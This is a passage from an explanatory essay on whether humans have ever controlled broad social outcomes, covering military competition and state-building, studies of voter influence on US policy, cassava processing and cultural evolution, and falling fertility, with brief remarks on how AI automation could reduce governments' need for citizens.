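China shows that the foreign threat did not guarantee modernization. Koyama (2018) treats the growing Western threat as a critical juncture for both China and Japan, after which Japan built up its state broadly and China did so to a more limited extent. Outside pressure alone doesn't easily explain this difference, since the Chinese state was more centralized to begin with. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, look for an explanation in each state's ability to adopt the practices that worked best elsewhere. The difference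 contributed to China's defeat in the war of 1894–95 against Japan, which took Taiwan.

Japan's rulers could therefore decide whether to modernize, but not whether other countries had modern navies. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in a different way, by making more modest reforms and ceding territory to Britain and France. Most Japanese people had less choice than their rulers. When villagers in several regions rioted against conscription in 1873, the government suppressed the riots and kept the policy.

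### How competition narrows the options

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a general account of such cases in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, because engineers, buyers and governments plainly make choices about technology. Dafoe argues that these choices can be real while the broad course stays much the same.

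Some combinations of technology and the institutions that go with it produce more wealth and military power than others. Societies with these combinations conquer or outgrow their neighbours, and other societies copy those combinations to avoid the same fate. Over time the successful combinations spread, even if most people would have preferred something else. Dafoe calls this process of competitive selection military–economic adaptationism.

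How much control people seem to have over technology depends on the scale at which one looks. The arguments among engineers and the interference of politicians in a single railway can make it seem that people were in charge. Japan built its first line to a narrower gauge than most of Europe used, and that choice could not have exposed it to conquest. Over a century, however, every major power built railways. Competition leaves people free when their options are about equally competitive, or when rivals are weak or far away. It leaves them much less freedom when one option brings a large advantage and a rival is ready to use it, which is what many governments now fear about AI.

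This account is the best support so far for the no-influence version of the objection, but it supports it only under certain conditions. Those conditions were mostly absent in Tokugawa Japan for two centuries. If people can end or soften a competition, they regain the choices it took from them.

### A simulation of war and large states

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tested how far military competition can explain where large states arose. They focused on what they call ultrasocial traits, norms and institutions that help millions of people cooperate but are a burden on the smaller groups that maintain them. One example is a professional bureaucracy. Another is trust in people from other ethnic groups, which leaves a group open to exploitation by those who trust only their own.

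The simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across. Every farming square starts as an independent state. Squares next to the Eurasian steppe also start with military technologies, which represent chariots, cavalry and similar inventions. These technologies gradually spread to neighbouring squares. Ultrasocial traits appear at random and disappear much more easily than they appear, so they would stay rare if nothing favoured them.

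War favours ultrasocial traits because they make a state more powerful. A state's power is 1 plus a constant times its number of squares times its average number of ultrasocial traits, with a bonus for defenders on high ground. If the attacker's power is A and the defender's is D, the attack succeeds with probability (A − D)/(A + D), and it always fails if A is smaller. If the constant is 1, an attacker with ten squares and an average of two traits has a power of 21. A lowland defender with five squares and an average of one trait has a power of 6, so the attack succeeds 56% of the time. If the attacker's average drops to one trait, its power falls to 11 and its chance of success falls to 29%.

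The winner annexes the losing square and is more likely to replace its culture if the winner has more military technologies. Large states can also break up, especially if they have few ultrasocial traits. Empires with good institutions spread because states without those institutions lose, even though no ruler in the simulation aims to build such an empire.

Turchin and colleagues compared their simulation's results with maps of large states between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, using 2,647 farming squares in each of three eras, or 7,941 data points. They then switched off parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered.

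| Version of the simulation | Variation in the data explained |
|---|---|
| Full version | 65% |
| High ground has no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology does not affect cultural replacement | 16% |

The full version has twelve adjustable settings. The 65% fit comes from favourable values, but the fit stays at around 50% or better over a broad range, which is impressive for such a simple simulation of three thousand years of history.

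The main criticism is that the fit does not show that war was the cause. Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, points out that nothing in the equations is specific to war or to ultrasocial traits. The "traits" could be any resource that makes a state powerful, and the "wars" could be migration, colonization or peaceful annexation. Thomas proposes a rival simulation in which complex society simply spreads from Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and northern China along trade routes and fertile land. If it fitted equally well, the case for war would be much weaker. Thomas also objects to using elevation to measure how defensible a place is, because a high plateau can be flat.

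Turchin replied that the rival simulation would assume part of what the original explains, because in the original all farming regions start out the same and the early centres emerge on their own. Currie, Turchin and colleagues later compared several explanations statistically in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (2020). A long history of farming and closeness to the steppe both predicted where large societies arose. This strengthens the evidence for the geographical pattern, but distance from the steppe could matter for reasons other than war.

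Thomas's criticism also matters for the question of control. Thomas cites evidence that chariots first spread through the Near East because elites wanted the prestige of owning them, and became important in war only later. Those elites were getting something they wanted, whereas a king who bought chariots because he feared his neighbours was reacting to a threat. The simulation can't be used to distinguish between these two reasons for adopting chariots.

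Other evidence suggests that individual states have had little effect on the course of military technology, even though people invented all of it. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, found that a state's population, territory and quality of government were not major predictors of how that technology changed. World population, connections between regions and earlier breakthroughs such as ironworking were much better predictors.

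### Why rulers needed their subjects

Military competition limited rulers' choices, but it also gave them reasons to bargain with their subjects. The sociologist Charles Tilly described how this happened in Europe in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) and later work. Rulers fought to remove rivals, and to pay for their wars they needed tax collectors, courts and records, which grew into the modern state. Tilly compared rulers to racketeers because they charged people for protection from dangers that the rulers had partly created. Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

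Taxpayers and recruits could resist, hide or rebel, so rulers often found it easier to offer them something than to force them. Over several centuries, these bargains produced parliaments, legal rights and eventually pensions, though hardly anyone had planned this. Tilly warned that in newer states that got their weapons and military training from foreign powers, armies had never had to bargain with the population for support, so the population had little power over them.

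How much rulers need ordinary people depends partly on the weapons used in war. The historian William McNeill's view in *The Pursuit of Power* is that the cost and scarcity of weapons affect how concentrated power is (summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Precis*, 2016). Morillo's comparison of cavalry and infantry fits this view. A horseman needs costly equipment and training from an early age, so small elites could dominate cavalry warfare, while infantry armies need large numbers of ordinary men.

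Mass armies gave conscripts an argument for the vote. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. Japanese conscripts waited much longer. In the country's first national election, in 1890, a tax requirement limited the vote to about 1% of the population. Conscripts fought China and Russia before most of them could vote, and men aged 25 and over gained the vote regardless of wealth only in 1925, 52 years after conscription began. Campaigners had appealed to military service, but riots over the price of rice in 1918 and competition between political parties also pushed the government towards reform. Japanese women, who had never served as conscripts, got the vote in 1945, during the American occupation.

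Military service was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the vote. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of people and never gave them a free choice of government. Rulers who depend on people can also have a reason to use them up as well as a reason to look after them. Japan's military leaders depended on conscripts in the 1930s and 1940s, and sent some two million of them to their deaths.

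### Governments that live on oil

Oil revenue can fund a state without much taxation, so it offers a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other factors. Ross suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support, and spend more on police and soldiers. He also suggested that oil wealth may bring fewer of the social changes, such as more education and specialized work, that usually help democracy.

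Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. Many Middle Eastern states, for instance, had authoritarian rulers before they produced oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income rose.

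Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. The timing makes sense because foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to receive far more of the money. Their reading of the evidence is the better one, though it rests on a few decades and a modest number of oil states. Oil also seems mainly to help existing autocrats stay in power. Norway was a well-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

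Some autocrats with oil provide for their people. Several Gulf monarchies give citizens free health care, cheap fuel and government jobs, but little say over who governs. People can live well while having little control, as in the hypothetical economy where machines multiplied output.

### Armies and taxes without people

Even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries and guard its palaces, but a state with automated industry and an automated military might not. Soldiers have sometimes saved their fellow citizens by refusing orders, as in Petrograd in 1917, when troops joined the crowds that their officers had told them to shoot. A ruler with reliable military robots would not have to worry about such refusals.

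Military competition could then harm the people it once helped. Suppose two rival states each collect 100 in tax from automated companies. One spends 40 on its citizens and 60 on its forces, while the other spends 10 on its citizens and 90 on its forces. When people did the work and the fighting, some of the spending on citizens gave the state better workers and soldiers. If machines do both, that benefit disappears, and the more generous state has a third less to spend on defence than its rival. Even a government that cares about its citizens might cut their share for fear of losing a war.

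The objection that competition between states is nothing new leaves out this change. States have competed for thousands of years, but they have always needed large numbers of people to do it.

The outcome would still depend on how intense the rivalry was, and states could make agreements to reduce that rivalry. Rights can also outlast the bargains that produced them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer conscripted. But both governments still needed those men's taxes. If governments no longer needed their citizens' taxes either, citizens would have to rely much more on the vote itself, and on elected governments doing what voters want.

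## Do voters steer policy? The United States

Elections are the main way a whole population can try to steer its government. How well they work depends on three things that are easy to confuse. Policy matches opinion when the government does what most people want. It responds to opinion when the government would have acted differently if people had wanted something else. Voters can remove a government when it has to leave office if it loses an election.

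Policy can match public opinion without responding to it, as when a Gulf monarch happens to like cheap petrol as much as his subjects do. Voters can also vote out a government and get much the same policies from the next. Only responsiveness involves both influence and direction, which the philosopher Philip Pettit treats as the two parts of popular control.

People who object that humans were never in control can accept that policy often matches opinion, since markets also supply what people want without anyone directing them. They can also accept that voters remove governments. But those who claim that people have no influence at all have to deny that policy responds to opinion in ways that make a lasting difference.

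### How Gilens and Page measured influence

Earlier studies found that American federal policy agreed with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page tried to find out whether opinion was the cause. Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. They searched news reports and official records to see whether each change happened within four years.

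The surveys also asked about income, so Gilens could estimate support for each change among people at different income levels. People in the middle of the income distribution stood for average citizens. People at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of Americans, stood for economic elites, although their household income was only about $146,000 in 2012. Gilens and Page defended this choice with a 2011 survey in which the views of the richest 2% had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of views rise and fall in perfect step.)

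Gilens recorded where 43 powerful lobbies and industries stood on each change. He scored their overall position as the logarithm of one plus the number in favour, minus the logarithm of one plus the number against. Groups with only a mild view count as half. Three groups strongly in favour and one strongly against give ln 4 − ln 2, or about 0.69. The logarithms make the eleventh supporter count for less than the second.

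Gilens and Page then ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts the outcome when the others stay the same.

| Whose preferences | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have plenty of influence when tested alone, but almost none when tested together with the other groups. With the other two groups neutral, the chance of a policy change was about 30% whether hardly any average citizens wanted it or nearly all did. The chance rose from 18% when a fifth of affluent people were in favour to 45% when four-fifths were.

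Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but only because richer people happen to want it too. They called this "democracy by coincidence". If they are right, the no-influence version of the objection is true of most Americans, at least on the questions that pollsters ask. It would still not be true of humanity as a whole, which includes the affluent people and lobbyists who do influence policy.

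### Why the coefficient is hard to read

Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it difficult to tell whose wishes the government is following. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, both groups favour 45, of which 18 become law. Both oppose another 45, of which 9 become law. These 90 proposals suggest that support helps a proposal become law, but only the remaining ten can show whose support matters. The middle-income group alone favours five of those, and the affluent alone favour the other five.

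| Middle's five that become law | Affluent's five that become law | Middle's coefficient | Affluent's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Changing two outcomes out of 100 switches which group appears powerless. In the first row, the middle appears powerless. If one more of its proposals becomes law, the two groups appear equal. If one fewer of the affluent's proposals then becomes law, the affluent appear powerless.

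The two groups' views correlate at 0.8 in this example, close to the 0.78 in Gilens and Page's regression. Their estimate is less fragile because they have many more cases and measure how much support each proposal has, not just which side each group is on. But it still rests on fairly small differences between groups that usually agree.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to test how often the method goes wrong. He gave average citizens a true coefficient of 0.41, more than half that of the affluent, and the method still put it near zero over 20% of the time. Gilens replied that correlated preferences make estimates less precise but do not bias them, and that the margins of error already allowed for this. Gilens also found that Bashir had discarded about 95% of the simulated datasets, keeping an unusual set in which average citizens' preferences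 were only weakly linked to policy. Bashir had also weakened all the true coefficients by converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no. Without these two steps, the method went wrong less than 1% of the time.

Gilens had the stronger case in that exchange, but some of Bashir's other points are sound. All three factors together explain only about 7% of the variation in what became law, so this evidence doesn't show that either the affluent or the lobbies dominate policy. The data also include at least nine questions about the NAFTA trade agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the affluent.

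### Who wins when the two groups disagree?

A simpler test is to count how often each group gets its way. In *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on 1,594 of them, or about 90%, and disagreed on the other 185.

| Who favoured the proposal | Became law | Failed |
|---|---|---|
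| Only the affluent | 40 | 67 |
| Only the middle | 20 | 58 |

The affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%). This near-even split contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that average citizens "generally lose" such disagreements, but it is poor evidence that average citizens have influence. Most proposals fail, and 67 of the middle's 87 wins came when a proposal the affluent wanted failed. If the government had ignored both groups and passed about 32% of the proposals each group wanted, which was the overall rate for the 185, the middle would have won about 98 times instead of 87.

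The rates at which proposals became law are more informative. Proposals that only the affluent favoured became law 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured. Branham and colleagues conclude that the affluent have an advantage but are far from dominant. Poor people, at the 10th percentile of income, did worse. When they and the middle favoured a proposal that the affluent opposed, it became law 20% of the time, no better than the 24% for proposals that all three groups opposed.

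The political scientist Peter Enns argues that average citizens are represented nearly as well as the affluent even when their levels of support differ, because both groups tend to rank proposals in the same order. Suppose 70% of affluent
citizens and 85% of middle-income citizens want more money for schools, while 40% of the affluent and 55% of the middle-income group want a higher minimum wage. A government that followed either group would start with schools. Enns calls this coincidental representation.

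Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), replied that the middle and the affluent did not agree often enough to keep the middle satisfied. The affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), answered that this comparison covered only about 5% of the data, and that giving the middle the same success rate as the affluent would have changed about 20 policy outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

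Twenty outcomes could matter a great deal if one of them was the minimum wage. Enns and Gilens were also partly arguing about different things. Enns showed that policy matches the middle's wishes almost as well as it matches those of the affluent, whereas Gilens asked whether the middle's wishes make any difference. People who get what they want only because richer people want it too are in a weak position if the two groups' interests diverge. That could happen if the affluent came to live on the profits of AI while the middle lost its wages.

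### A reanalysis in 2026

Gilens had also found little influence for poor and middle-income people using a different method, which kept only the proposals where support in two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns 2026) shows that this method can hide real influence. The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears within each part of the data vanishes or reverses when the parts are combined.

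An invented example shows how this happens. The figures are the chances that a proposal becomes law. The example assumes equal numbers of each kind of proposal at 50% support.

| Support among the poor | Affluent like it more | Poor like it more | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | none | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | none | 35% | 35% |

Within each kind of proposal, an extra 20 points of support among the poor raises the chance of becoming law by 10 points. But the kind that the poor like more is less likely to become law overall, so when the two kinds are combined, support among the poor seems to make no difference.

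Enns found this pattern in the real data. Gilens's method gave a coefficient of 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. When Enns accounted for the difference between the two kinds of proposal, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31. He also found that the regression in the 2014 article was sensitive to a correction for survey error. Nobody knows how large that correction should be. Gilens and Page lowered the correlation between the views of middle-income and affluent people from 0.94 to 0.78 because they thought flaws in the surveys made the groups look more alike than they were.

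None of this shows that the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When Enns simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, his corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, because the two groups want similar things. He concludes that nobody can use these data to tell which income group the government listens to.

The affluent may still have an advantage. For a given level of support among the poor, the odds that a proposal became law were about three times as high if the affluent liked it more than the poor did. Enns points out that this pattern includes proposals that both groups disliked. For example, only 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a 1986 cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. In an exchange published as *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income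 citizens"?* (2026), he doubted that the pattern fits any usual idea of a policy advantage. But it is hard to see the pattern as equal treatment, even if it arose because businesses or politicians wanted the same proposals as the affluent.

Income may also be a poor way to identify the most powerful people. Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to count as affluent in these data, so the data reveal little about billionaires. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent, partly because it had neglected political party.

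There is better evidence that policy responds to the public as a whole. Enns found that public support strongly predicted which proposals became law, even after he accounted for the positions of business lobbies and mass-membership groups. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business lobbies, a gap small enough to be due to chance. These coefficients come from a different kind of regression, so they are not comparable with the 2014 figures. Enns's finding counts against the no-influence version of the objection, but not decisively, because lobbies and politicians also try to change what the public wants. When they succeed, policy can follow public opinion without the public having steered it.

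### Slow responses in the states

Following the same places over time gives a better idea of whether opinion changes before policy does. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw did this for the American states in *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), using records of opinion and policy that go back to the 1930s. In a typical year, a state's policies move only slightly towards what its public wants, but over decades these shifts add up to large changes. Policies move partly because voters elect different people and partly because politicians adapt to stay in office. But Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s, so their governments had little electoral reason to respond to those citizens.

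This is good evidence of collective control, but the control is slow. If a state closes 5% of the remaining gap between policy and opinion each year, it will have closed 23% of the original gap after five years, 40% after ten and 79% after thirty. That may be fast enough for schools or pensions. But if AI displaced people from most of their roles within five to ten years, which is possible according to Todd's summary of gradual disempowerment, most of the gap would still be open by the end of that period.

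### Removing a government

Voters can act much faster when they remove a government. Americans voted out sitting presidents in 1980, 1992 and 2020. The threat of removal could restrain politicians even if they ignored opinion on particular policies, because a president who expects voters to judge the results has a reason to avoid recessions and lost wars. Gilens and Page could not test this idea, since their surveys recorded which policies people wanted, not how they would later judge the results.

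Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters hand out these rewards and punishments almost blindly. They found that voters punish the party in power for droughts and floods, and judge the economy mainly by the last few months before an election. In their best-known example, sharks killed four people off New Jersey in July 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson then lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties. If voters behave like this, they influence who governs but do little to steer policy.

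The shark example is weak. In 2018, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined many more shark attacks and found little sign that they reduced presidents' vote share. There is stronger evidence that voters have short memories about the economy, which gives politicians a reason to arrange good news for election years. Even so, a crude power to remove governments is worth having, because it lets people get rid of a disastrous one without a war and without having to agree on what should replace its policies.

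Voters' ability to remove a leader also depends on the officials who run elections. After the 2020 election, President Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to overturn his defeat there. Raffensperger, a Republican who had supported Trump, refused, whereas an automated system controlled by the losing side would have complied.

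## Cassava processing and falling birth rates: cultural change that no one directs

Customs have no equivalent of an election, a fixed date on which people can change course. People learn how to cook, marry and bring up children from those around them, and pass on what they learn with small changes. Some customs spread and others die out. This process of cultural evolution has sometimes served people remarkably well, even though nobody is in charge of it. Those benefits complicate the claim that humans were never in control, which should be easy to defend in the case of customs.

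### Making a poisonous root safe

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that grows in poor soil where other crops do badly. Its cells contain a cyanide compound and an enzyme that breaks the compound down. When an insect or a cook crushes the cells, the two mix and release cyanide. Large doses kill, and small doses over many years can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs.

The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon mainly grow bitter varieties of cassava, which contain a lot of cyanide, although milder ones are available. Wilson and Dufour (*Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, 2002) suspected that this was partly because bitter cassava reliably yields more. Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two days before baking them into bread. This work takes about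 a quarter of their day. No single step removes all the cyanide. In a Brazilian method of making cassava flour, the cyanide falls from about 160 milligrams per kilogram in the raw root to 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting.

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, uses cassava to argue that a culture can contain knowledge that none of its members has. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of his argument from *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). Henrich imagines a Tukanoan mother who, trying to save time, finds that boiling cassava removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so she drops the other processing steps. Her family feels fine for years and then falls ill, and she has no reason to suspect the cassava.

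Henrich calls such a custom causally opaque, meaning the people who follow it cannot easily tell what each step is for. He thinks it developed through selection among customs. People copy the healthy, successful and admired members of their community, often without asking why those people do what they do. Routines that happen to keep families healthy therefore spread.

Sometimes people may even benefit from not understanding a custom. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. The cracks were probably close to random, so the choice of hunting places would have been too, and the caribou could not have learned which places to avoid. Hunters who realised that the bone could not predict anything might have gone back to their favourite spots and caught less.

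In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin doubt that the Tukanoans need so much faith in tradition. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and most of the poison. The two-day wait is harder to explain, so Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on Tukanoan cassava, whether it affects the taste. She replied that it makes the bread more like sourdough and improves the texture, and that people often remark on how well a woman makes bread. A preference for better bread would explain the wait. The Tukanoans might like the taste only because they are used to it, and Mercier and Morin suggest checking this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the wait.

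If Mercier and Morin are right, people did steer the process, but they were trying to make good bread. They didn't need to aim at preventing paralysis decades later, because the steps that made good bread also happened to prevent it. In either account, the custom's spread depended on people's health, because a recipe that crippled its users would have left fewer healthy cooks for others to copy.

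The custom protects people only while they can follow it. A comment under Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing. But the harvest had failed, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, and poor farmers sold all of theirs. They came home so hungry that they ate the roots straight from the field.

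### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi recreated cultural evolution on a small scale in a laboratory. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Weights close to the hub make it easier for the wheel to pick up speed, and an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start.

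The students worked in chains of five, with each student standing for a generation. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. Pay depended partly on how well that next student did. After the attempts, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

In 14 such chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth (the maximum was about 154). A run that had taken about 29 seconds now took about 25. But the students' understanding did not improve. Their average test score was 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

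In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. This didn't make the wheels improve faster. Most theories were wrong or covered only one of the two principles, and students who inherited a theory about one principle understood the other less well. They tried fewer kinds of wheel, so they had less chance to discover what the theory had left out.

François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test had missed some learning. Every question offered "no difference" as an answer, which was never correct, and students who guessed might have chosen it a third of the time. The team built its own wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding did rise along with the wheel's speed.

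Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the study with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Test scores rose only slightly, but the written theories improved markedly over the first four generations, and better theories correlated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels, whereas they had practised building them. The theories got worse in the fifth generation, perhaps because those participants knew nobody would read them.

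The students were clearly reasoning from the start. Morin told Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. Derex and colleagues had argued only that a technology can improve faster than its users' understanding of it, which does not rule out such reasoning. A weaker form of their claim holds up in the later experiments, since people with a patchy understanding of the physics still got close to the best possible wheel.

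They could do so because everyone wanted a fast wheel and saw the result of each attempt within a minute. People can direct a process they only partly understand if they learn quickly whether it is working. They don't get such quick feedback about chronic poisoning, or about many of the slower changes in how they live.

Culture also shapes what people want, which makes it harder to judge whether they are directing it. Henrich uses chillies to show that culture can override instinct. Chillies contain a chemical that causes pain, and babies reject it, but children in the Mexican highlands gradually learn to enjoy the burn without being forced, because they want to be like people they admire. An outcome may therefore match people's wishes because their wishes have changed to fit it. This could be true of the number of children people want.

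### Fewer children than governments want

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if she had them at the current rate for each age. A country with low child mortality and no migration needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population steady. The world's rate was about 5 in the 1960s and is now about 2.2, according to United Nations estimates. South Korea's was about 6 in 1960. It fell to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest in the country's history, then rose to 0.75 in 2024 and about 0.8 in 2025.

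At a fertility rate of 0.8, each generation is about 38% as large as the one before. A hundred people would have 38 children and about 15 grandchildren. As adults, those grandchildren would have to support a far larger number of old people.

The government wanted the first part of this fall. From 1962 it promoted contraception and urged couples to have small families, because it thought rapid population growth would keep the country poor. Fertility dropped below 2.1 in the early 1980s, but the campaign continued into the 1990s. In 2006 the government began a series of plans to raise the birth rate. By its own count, it had spent about 380 trillion won (roughly $280 billion) on them by 2023. Over the same period, fertility fell from 1.13 to 0.72.

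The total overstates the government's effort to raise the birth rate. The Korea Development Institute, a state research body, found that only about half of the 2023 budget went to measures directly related to low birth rates. Much of the rest was housing support. Fertility might also have fallen further without the spending, so the decline doesn't prove that the money had no effect.

Studies that compare places with different policies generally find small effects on fertility. The economist Wookun Kim compared Korean districts that paid different cash bonuses for babies, and estimated that without the bonuses the national fertility rate in 2015 would have been a few per cent lower. Larger payments can have larger effects. Quebec offered up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a third child from the late 1980s, and Kevin Milligan's *Subsidizing the Stork* (2005) found that fertility rose by about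 a quarter among families eligible for the full amount. But some parents respond to a bonus by having a child earlier, without having more children overall. Anne Gauthier's 2007 review of research in rich countries found that policies affected the timing of births more than the total number of children people had. Reliable childcare has a better record than one-off payments.

Matching Quebec's rise of a quarter would take South Korea's fertility rate only from 0.8 to 1.0, and reaching the replacement level of 2.1 would require a rise of more than 160%. The recent recovery is also hard to credit to policy, because couples who had put off weddings during the pandemic were marrying, and an unusually large group of women had reached their early thirties.

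Individuals, meanwhile, have gained a great deal of control. Reliable contraception lets a couple decide whether to have a child, and women with their own income can more easily refuse a marriage they don't want. Each couple largely decides the size of its own family but has almost no effect on the size of the next generation. People's choices together influence that total, but nobody has worked out how to bring it to the level most governments want.

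Some of the fall in birth rates seems to come from competition between parents, much as diners in the shouting restaurant raise their voices to be heard over each other. South Korean parents spent about 29 trillion won on private tuition in 2024, largely to help their children keep up with classmates whose parents were doing the same. When each child costs so much, people have fewer. A military government banned most private tutoring in 1980, but families found ways round the ban and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2000. Fertility kept falling during the ban, so competition over schooling can't be the whole explanation.

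A government can change the birth rate more forcefully if it takes control away from individuals. In 1966, Romania's communist government banned abortion for most women, when few had access to modern contraception. The fertility rate almost doubled within a year, from 1.9 to about 3.7. It then fell for most of the next two decades as women found other ways to avoid having children, and unsafe abortions killed thousands of them. The ban gave some control over the birth rate to the country's dictator, not to the Romanian people.

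### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Robin Hanson has argued since 2024 that humanity's culture is drifting in a harmful direction because the process that used to correct it has broken down, and he regards low fertility as a symptom of this drift. *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares culture to a car, which stays on the road if the driver's corrections are good enough for the speed and the bends. Culture similarly needs enough variety and selection to cope with the pace of change.

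According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his 2024 talk, Hanson thinks evolution between cultures matters more than evolution within them, just as it does for species. Competition within a culture can improve whatever individuals are free to vary, such as tools and business methods, and these are improving faster than ever. But one person cannot easily depart from a norm that everyone else enforces, such as the proper age to marry, so bad norms disappear mainly when whole cultures that hold them fail.

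Hanson describes hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures three centuries ago, each reluctant to change and at risk from famine, disease and war. If one adopted a harmful norm, its neighbours soon replaced it. Nations later absorbed these cultures, and educated elites across nations have since come to share much the same values. Peace and wealth also allow cultures with harmful norms to survive.

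While selection has weakened, norms have changed faster. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so old norms stop fitting new conditions. Hanson adds that people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last. He concludes that norms have probably been drifting into "maladaptation", meaning that groups who follow them will shrink or disappear. His main example is falling fertility, but he suspects that rising mental illness, excessive regulation and overspending on education and medicine have the same cause.

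If the trend continues, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. He expects religious groups that keep apart and have many children, such as the Amish, to come to dominate the world. There are a little over 400,000 Amish in North America. If they kept doubling every twenty years, there would be about 400 million in two centuries and more than six billion in 280 years. This assumes that their children stay Amish and their way of life survives such growth.

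Fertility is by far his best example because it clearly affects whether a group persists. The others could be ordinary policy mistakes. Even so, it is unclear whether a shared elite culture caused the decline in fertility. Iran's fertility rate fell from over 6 births per woman to about 2 within roughly two decades, under a revolutionary government that rejected Western values. Schooling for girls, lower child mortality and city life may reduce fertility even in cultures that otherwise have little in common.

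One reader of Overcoming Bias disputes that culture is becoming uniform. The reader argues that when a country had three television networks, people heard the same stories and knew the same public figures. Now they choose from millions of channels, and they have different heroes and believe different facts. Hanson could reply that people with different heroes still marry late and have one child, but he would then need a better measure of uniformity than the spread of elite tastes.

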